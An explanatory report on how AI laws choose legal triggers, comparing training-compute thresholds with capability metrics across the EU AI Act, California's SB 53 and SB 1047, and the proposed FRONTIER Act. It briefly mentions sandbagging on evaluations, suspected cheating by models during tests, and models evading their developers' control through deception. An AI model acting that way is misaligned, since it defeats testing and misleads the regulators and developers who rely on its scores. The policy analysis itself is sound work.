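# What a measure of dangerous AI capability needs before a law can rely on it

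## What is a legal trigger, and why do AI laws count training compute?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to a small number of models and the companies that build them. To single these out, a law needs a legal trigger, which is a condition that makes a duty apply to a model or its developer. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train the model. A developer can work out that figure early, and an inspector can check it later. But lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, and the amount of computation is only loose evidence of that. Many people would therefore prefer a trigger that measures ability directly. Whether anyone can build a good enough measure depends on testing methods as much as on law.

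### What a trigger does in a statute

Laws use triggers to decide whom they cover, to decide when stricter duties begin, and to justify an order against a particular model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), uses triggers for all three purposes.

The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using enough computation, and the company must publish a report on the model when releasing it. Stricter duties depend on the size of the company. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate. The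 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a single model, whatever the developer's revenue or spending, on a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing.

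Mistakes do more harm in some of these uses than in others. A coverage trigger that catches a harmless model makes its developer write an unnecessary report, but an order based on a bad measurement halts a product for no reason, and the government will have to justify that measurement to a judge. A rough proxy may therefore be good enough for coverage but useless for an order. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill's test for blocking a model is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A count of the arithmetic operations used in training could not establish that a model meets this test.

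### The terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Operations per second would be the car's speed. Statutes write training compute as powers of ten because the totals are so large. The two figures that matter here are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the second being ten times the first.

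A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One well-known example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Scores on both depend on elicitation, the work a tester does to bring out the most a model can do, such as writing better prompts or allowing more tools, time and attempts. A tester who does too little of this can get a low score from a very capable model. Saturation is the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them.

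A capability metric is a number that measures how well a model performs a defined set of tasks under stated test conditions. A capability threshold is the value of that metric, or sometimes a described ability, that triggers a duty.

### The compute triggers of December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold when no model on the market had crossed it. President Trump revoked the order, but state legislators kept the number. The table lists the main triggers, based on a Center for Data Innovation survey, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and the text of the federal bill.

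| Law | Status | Compute line | Company test for stricter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in California |
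| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Proposed | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service, records that the federal bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees.

Unlike the American thresholds, the European one creates a rebuttable presumption. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is treated as posing systemic risk unless its developer proves otherwise. The developer can do this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, so evidence about capability can already serve as a defence under European law.

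The laws also differ in what they count. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The EU AI Act counts cumulative compute, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model wrote). The U.S. House of Representatives' bill counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. A developer near a threshold could therefore get different totals for the same model under the Act and the bill.

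### Why compute suits a statute

Training compute is attractive as a legal trigger mostly for practical reasons. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives six: compute corresponds roughly to performance, no one can train a model without it, it is objective, developers can estimate it before training, regulators can verify it afterwards, and it costs so much for frontier models that a high threshold excludes universities and small firms.

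Training compute is easy to estimate before a run and to verify afterwards. Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The developer knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the booking before the run begins. Afterwards, the same quantities appear in invoices and machine logs, so an auditor can repeat the calculation without running the model.

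When a duty applies before a model's release, it matters whether people can tell early that the duty has been triggered. The FRONTIER Act applies even to a company that has only started training a model. At that stage there is no finished model to test, and the planned amount of compute is one of the few facts about the model that anyone can record.

### Where the count fails

As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same performance, so a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models. The same law-journal article cites research estimating that, every nine months, better algorithms for language models contribute as much as doubling the training budget. If a given level of performance takes C₀ operations today, then after t months it takes about C₀ × 2^(−t/9), which is a tenfold drop in roughly 30 months. On that trend, what took 10²⁶ operations when California's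 law came into force in January 2026 would take 10²⁵ by the middle of 2028, and a developer who trained such a model would have no duties under the statute. The rate is an average from past years and may not hold, but even at half that rate, the tenfold drop would take only about five years.

Distillation is a faster way to get a capable model under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model inherits much of the large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation points out that quantization (storing a model's parameters less precisely) and pruning (deleting the parts that matter least) also yield smaller models that keep much of the original's ability. New York's original RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage to match California's wording.

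Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. In September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed an earlier compute-based bill called SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before replying and gets better results when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that the smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later, its successor o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields. The other leading developers have since adopted the same approach. A system might also run hundreds of these small models in parallel on one problem, and a per-model count would still classify each one as small.

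The approach has also made training compute harder to define. Pre-training used to take roughly 99 percent of the total, so disputes about the remainder hardly mattered. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a statute must now settle whether to count work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, whether to count compute used on an experimental technique that added nothing, and whether training ever ends if a model goes on learning after release. A legislature could answer any of these questions, but another may answer differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the interpretation that keeps it below.

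Some capable models fall below the compute threshold, while a growing number of ordinary ones exceed it. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 to 20 months. The first model above 10²⁶ was Grok 3, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, as the Center for Data Innovation reports. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that one of the thresholds in European and American rules would capture between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Legislators set these thresholds to single out a handful of systems. Several of the laws provide for reviewing or changing the figure, but no new figure would solve both problems. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but also miss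 more distilled and efficient ones, and lowering it to catch those would bring in even more ordinary models.

### From compute to capability to risk

All of these failures come from using compute to stand in for capability, and capability to stand in for risk.

Part of the first step is well understood. Scaling laws, which are equations that researchers fit to many training runs, show that a model's error in predicting unseen data falls smoothly as compute rises. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a benchmark of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for perfect answers can hide gradual improvement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts that this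 may happen but argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. Under either explanation, a regulator could not have predicted from compute alone when the model would start getting sums right.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether a model's risk changes at any particular level of compute. Nobody has identified such a level. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to be catastrophic, and most supporters of SB 1047 defended the figure only as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

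Replacing compute with a capability metric would still leave the step from capability to risk, which gets less attention and needs its own evidence. How much harm a model does also depends on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and what other tools they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and the other is much weaker but has learned some non-public data on biological threats. Each might pass a test on its own, and the danger comes from using them together. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a weapon counts towards catastrophic risk only if that help is not publicly available. A law therefore needs evidence of uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with their chance without it. A high score on a chemistry benchmark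 does not establish uplift.

### Sparing small developers, or regulating companies

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these faults but ask what else could determine which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, proposes a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would restrict a model only if the test results justified it. Without the threshold, every new model would need an expensive evaluation, which startups, unlike large companies, often cannot afford. Other criteria, such as a model's number of users or demonstrated impact, work less well because they are known only after release.

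This is a good argument for using compute to decide coverage as long as the threshold stays near the frontier, but that condition is now in dispute. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill for setting its threshold at 10²⁵, which he said would eventually cover startups far below frontier scale, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Transformer's argument also concerns only the first appearance of a dangerous ability, which it expects in the models with the most compute. It expressly sets aside what to do once the ability spreads to smaller models.

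Sources also disagree about whether developers would evade a compute threshold. Transformer considers it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, which seems right. But Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* describes the temptation to avoid the extra scrutiny lawfully, by reaching the same ability with less compute. Startups, universities and Chinese companies short of chips were already looking for ways to use less compute for their own reasons.

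Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Frontier companies change far more slowly than their products, so the figure would need less revision. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The law could also cover dangers that have little to do with any single model, such as algorithm theft or sabotage by staff. They compare this approach to American financial regulation, which imposes many duties on institutions because their products change quickly, and contrast it with drug regulation, where duties apply to each product.

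A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators have long experience with that tactic, and the FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. The choice of financial measure also matters, because a laboratory that spends billions before it earns much could stay below California's revenue threshold while meeting the federal bill's spending test. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models made by small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then be inadequate, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

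They also argue against capability triggers in principle. If a developer's duties began when it found a dangerous property in its model, the developer would have a reason not to look, and the public depends heavily on developers for knowledge of these properties. This is a strong argument against using capability to decide whom a law covers. It is weaker where the law already requires a developer to test because of its training compute or company size, since not testing would then be illegal, though the developer could still test with little effort.

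Compute and company size can therefore settle between them whom a law covers, and company size can separate light duties from heavy ones. Neither can show that a particular model is dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards or to justify a government order. A capability metric that did that work would need the following properties:

- The result must exist before the step that the duty governs, whether that step is further training, use inside the company or release.
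- A stated elicitation standard must fix how hard the tester tries, in prompts, tools, time and attempts.
- Competent testers who work separately on the same model must place it on the same side of the threshold.
- Neither the developer nor the model should be able to move the score away from the model's true ability, for instance by sandbagging, which means scoring low on purpose.
- A higher score must go with a greater chance of the harm that the law is meant to prevent.
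- The threshold must keep its meaning as models improve and tests reach saturation.
- A developer must be able to learn enough about the method, and about its own result, to challenge both in court.

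## Which laws have tried to define models by what they can do?

Since 2023, lawmakers have tried several times to define regulated models by ability, and each time they also kept a compute threshold. In the United States, only the threshold remained as a test of which models are covered. The European Union enacted both, and its compute threshold formally creates only a presumption about a model's ability.

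### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The main one was based on abilities and covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. It also covered models that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from using them.

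The second definition was a placeholder. The order told the Department of Commerce to write and update technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that applying the description of dangerous abilities takes subjective judgement, while a developer can check the number of operations for itself. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the description never determined whether any company had to report.

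California's SB 1047 tied a model's ability more closely to its training compute. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The drafters wanted to cover later models that reached the same ability with less compute.

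Because this clause depended on expected performance, a developer could have applied it before training. At the rate of algorithmic progress given in the previous section, it would have worked like a falling compute threshold, starting at 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024 and reaching roughly 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. But the reference model did not exist, because no model released in 2024 had passed 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have had to guess how such a model would have scored and then compare its own planned model with that guess. The clause also did not name the benchmarks, and it gave no rule for a model that beat the reference on one benchmark and fell short on another.

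Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the performance clause and added a cost floor, so that a newly trained model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, this adjusted the law's scope in the opposite direction. The May version would have covered powerful models trained on little compute, while the final one would have exempted models whose compute had become cheap. If the price of 10²⁶ operations fell to $50 million, for example, a developer could have used twice that many operations without being covered. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

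### The European test

Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute above 10²⁵ operations only creates the presumption described earlier, so a model below that threshold can also qualify.

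This definition adjusts as models improve, so it avoids the main weakness of a fixed number. However, it measures a model against other models and not against any level of danger. A model that could help an attacker in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when it may no longer count as one of the most advanced. The definition suits a law meant to monitor the newest models better than one meant to address a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, that stays dangerous after better models arrive.

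The European Commission can also place a model in the category by designating it under Articles 51 and 52, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It uses seven criteria in Annex XIII. One is the model's results on benchmarks and other capability evaluations. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The annex has no rule for weighing these criteria and no numerical threshold for capability. It does have one for reach, under which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

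Article 52 lets a developer contest its model's classification. A developer whose model meets or will meet the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category. If the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months later. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer when compute puts a model in the category and on the Commission when it designates one.

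Neither route has a public precedent. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). News outlets appear to have reported no designation under Article 52 and no successful rebuttal by early December. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a developer and the Commission could settle a rebuttal by letter, but it leaves other developers with no example of the test results that would persuade the Commission.

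### How SB 53 turned ability into risk

Newsom's veto led to a working group, whose report led to SB 53. Earlier drafts of that bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. Legislators folded that definition into "catastrophic risk" as one of the changes they made to answer opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a September hearing.

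The final text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways: giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Having one of these abilities is no longer enough, because there must also be a foreseeable path from the ability to an incident of that size. Information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count.

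The definition also does less than its counterpart in the executive order. Compute and revenue determine which models the law covers, and the definition determines only what a covered developer has to assess and disclose. Under the same round of amendments, a model below the compute threshold stays outside the law however capable it is. The legislature knew that this left a gap. In one of the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

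The legislature will have to vote again to change the coverage rules. In July 2025 the bill still let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law only requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations every year. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and California's official listing for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August 2026. The department could recommend a capability criterion, but its recommendation would not be binding.

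### The proposals of 2026

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to assign the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. CAISI would consult industry and write a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, with a process for regular updates. A single federal definition would also stop the state and European ones from diverging further. CAISI is a sensible choice for the work, but the proposal does not address the difficult questions of which capabilities it should measure and how.

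Anthropic's draft federal bill uses expected harm to decide when a model can be stopped. Its figures, given in the previous section, are close to those in SB 53. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which relays a Politico report on the confidential draft, the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as they remained independent. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to stop the release.

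The bill would still test capability, but through evidence presented to a judge, so it would not need to name a score. An evaluator could bring any result that bears on the risk, and the judge would decide what it proves. This makes the law less likely to go out of date, but it also makes each case harder, since the judge would have to forecast deaths or damage from a laboratory result with no agreed method for doing so. In the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce makes the first finding and defends it at a hearing afterwards, so a weak measurement could halt a model for a while before anyone outside the government examined it.

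California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November 2026, after Governor Newsom asked four outside experts and several state agencies to recommend changes to the state's laws. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Shutdown orders would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

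The report does seem to change which companies are covered, though not based on what their models can do. Neither the announcement nor the news story lists a new coverage rule. But Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, includes one from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. AVERI agrees with the report that large investment in AI research and development should be enough to make a company a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. In the same collection, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, credits the report with fixing the scope of existing state laws. A spending test would close the gap in California's revenue threshold, but cheap models with dangerous abilities could still escape coverage. The announcement also mentions baseline standards for "all AI companies", a far wider group,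 but that may only be loose wording in a press release.

The cap on self-improvement is closer to a capability trigger, because it depends on what a system can do and how much of the work it does alone. It would also need the most careful definition, because developers already use AI for much of their own coding and research. A law would have to specify how little human involvement there must be for the cap to apply. All of this now depends on the legislature and on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly from January. Even the existing law, SB 53, leaves California with design choices to make, including which companies to cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice.

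A proposed California ballot measure would delegate even more, again creating a body to set the threshold instead of setting it in the text. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission would decide each year which companies to regulate, write criteria for "AI capability expansions" and, in limited circumstances, delay those expansions.

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

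The most detailed capability thresholds are in AI companies' safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

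OpenAI's definition is a full capability trigger, because it describes an ability and a duty follows from it. It is also more specific than anything in the statutes. The executive order referred to "powerful offensive cyber operations", while OpenAI's text specifies the kind of flaw, the kind of target and the amount of human help. But the definition names no test or score, and OpenAI's own leadership decides whether a model has reached the level, with advice from an internal safety group.

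Developers wrote these thresholds themselves, but California law gives them some indirect force. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must follow its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Penalties reach $1 million. A developer that promises certain safeguards at a certain level of capability and then ignores the promise may therefore break the law.

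The developer still controls the content. SB 53 sets no minimum level for the thresholds, and a developer that makes a material change to its framework need only publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This may reward vagueness, since a regulator can prove a breach of a precise promise more easily than of a loose one. That is one reason for the state to write the thresholds, as California's November report proposes to do with its baseline standards.

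### Describing an ability or naming a score

A law can describe an ability in words, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or it can name a test, the conditions for running it and the score at which a duty begins. None of the frontier-AI laws enacted in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois names a test and a score. The EU comes nearest, because Article 51(3) of its AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. The May 2024 text of California's SB 1047, which never became law, referred to benchmarks but did not name any.

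A statute that describes a dangerous capability in words keeps its meaning when a benchmark goes out of use, and it states what the legislature fears. Judges and regulators routinely apply phrases like "material risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests putting a general description in the statute and specific criteria in regulations that an agency can revise. Executive Order 14110 had this structure, but the agency never issued its criteria.

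A description alone leaves much undecided. Executive Order 14110, for example, covered models that could help make weapons by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". If 20 out of 100 novices completed a laboratory task using only the internet and 30 out of 100 completed it with a model's help, one official could call the change substantial because success rose by half, and another could disagree because 70 people still failed. A second team might coach its novices in how to question the model and get 45 successes. The definition doesn't specify which result counts, who qualifies as a non-expert, whether one laboratory task can stand for making a weapon, or who decides when testers disagree. A developer therefore couldn't be sure before release whether the definition covered its model.

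Someone therefore has to build the tests that this wording relies on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of one governance proposal, objects that the proposal's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist", and that single sentences in the proposal call for several years of work. The same objection applies to most of the proposals above.

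Naming a score in the law would remove much of this uncertainty but tie the law to one measure. In the 1990s, American export controls defined supercomputers by millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* the controls were ineffective at best for several years. That measure was a simple count of arithmetic operations, whereas a score for dangerous ability would also depend on the choice of tasks and on how hard the tester tried.

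## Can capability be known early enough to trigger a duty?

Some duties have to begin before a model exists to test. A regulator who wants notice of a large training run needs it while the developer is still planning the run. A developer has to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy, as soon as they are worth stealing. The table shows what people can know at each stage of a model's life and which duty has to begin then.

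| Stage | Training compute | Capability | Duty that begins here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimate | Forecast only | Notification |
| Pre-training | Running total | Quick tests of unfinished versions | Security of the weights |
| Post-training (later training in reasoning and following instructions) | Nearly final | First full test | Full risk assessment |
| Internal use | Final | Full test, plus incidents from real work | Limits on the model's use inside the company |
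| Release | Final | Full test | Safety report, or a bar on release |
| Later upgrades | Rises only with more training | Can rise without more training | Re-testing |

For compute, European law already follows this early schedule. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two-week notification period can start when a developer learns that a model will meet the condition. The law firm Steptoe reports that the AI Office expects developers to estimate total compute before a large run, and to notify even if training is unfinished. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ operations on its third day.

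A model's capability cannot be measured before training starts, so a duty that depends on a test result cannot apply to the decision to start training. Partly for this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) rules out capability evaluations as a first filter for now. Testing unfinished versions of a model and forecasting its score can each provide some of the information earlier.

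### Testing unfinished versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and can test any of them. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they have chosen and justified in their safety framework. Those points may depend on time, training compute, stage of development or inference compute, which is the computation a model uses when it answers. The results can lead to a full assessment.

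A checkpoint from pre-training can score far below the finished model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared raw models with the best post-trained models built with the same amount of compute. The raw models scored close to the post-trained ones on a benchmark that mostly tests knowledge, but well below them on hard mathematics and following instructions, where a larger raw model sometimes scored lower than a smaller one. Early tests may therefore show how much a model has learned about pathogens well before they show how well it can work through an attack on a network. A developer could first put a copy of the checkpoint through a short version of post-training, but the score would then depend on how closely the short version matched the real one.

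### Forecasting the score

Researchers disagree about how well compute predicts a benchmark score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula links the two reliably. In the experiments in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), however, models trained with less compute gave useful forecasts of a target model's performance only if their compute was within about a factor of 100 of the target's. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need comparable models trained with at least about 10²⁴ operations, an affordable one percent of the planned compute.

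Zhang and colleagues forecast a ceiling for each level of compute, a score that 98 percent of post-trained models should not exceed, and then checked it against models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models at or below the ceiling was within two percentage points of 98 percent. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. But they tested it only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, and new frontier training runs often use more.

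*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. The typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the method. The most accurate forecasts started from a model's release date, and forecasts that started from compute did worse in two of three comparisons. The paper also forecast scores for January 2026. In a separate survey, whose results Epoch AI has published, 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

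| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | None | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

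Both forecasts were furthest below the result, in percentage points, on the cybersecurity benchmark. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was a 30 percent chance, and OpenAI did raise it. These are only two cases, but they concern the abilities that legislators worry about most, and the forecasts were too low in both.

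Longer trends have held up fairly well, with some exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that extending the trend as of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because models that reason at length had just arrived. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked an April 2025 forecast of the length of coding task that models can complete. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as the graph first published showed, which contained an error.

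Errors of this size matter near a threshold. Suppose a duty begins at a score of 70 percent, the forecast is 62 percent and the typical error is 8 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the finished model has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 70 percent. Most of these forecasts are also for the best model in the world on a given date, but a regulator would need a forecast for a particular company's next model.

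A forecast is therefore weak grounds for forbidding a training run, but it can help decide when to test and how early to prepare safeguards. The Code of Practice uses forecasts in this way. A developer that has defined levels of risk must estimate when it will have a model above the highest level its existing models have reached. It may give the estimate as a range or a set of probabilities.

### How long a test takes

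METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, measures the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access and choose the software that lets the model use tools. Runs crash, tasks need repair, and several people review suspected cheating. METR also has too few staff to test every notable model. As of May 2026, it had not measured several recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

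Read literally, Article 52 of the EU AI Act can start the two-week notification period on the day a model acquires high-impact capabilities, even if nobody has noticed. An evaluation that began that day could use up the whole period. A notification duty based on capability would work better if the period started when the test result arrived, with a separate deadline for starting the test.

The Code requires a developer to settle its safety framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The developer must also send the AI Office a report on the model before it goes on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. Two weeks might be enough for one evaluation. If the result were bad, the developer would need more time to build safeguards and have them tested, so a bar on release has to last until that work is done rather than expire on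 a fixed date.

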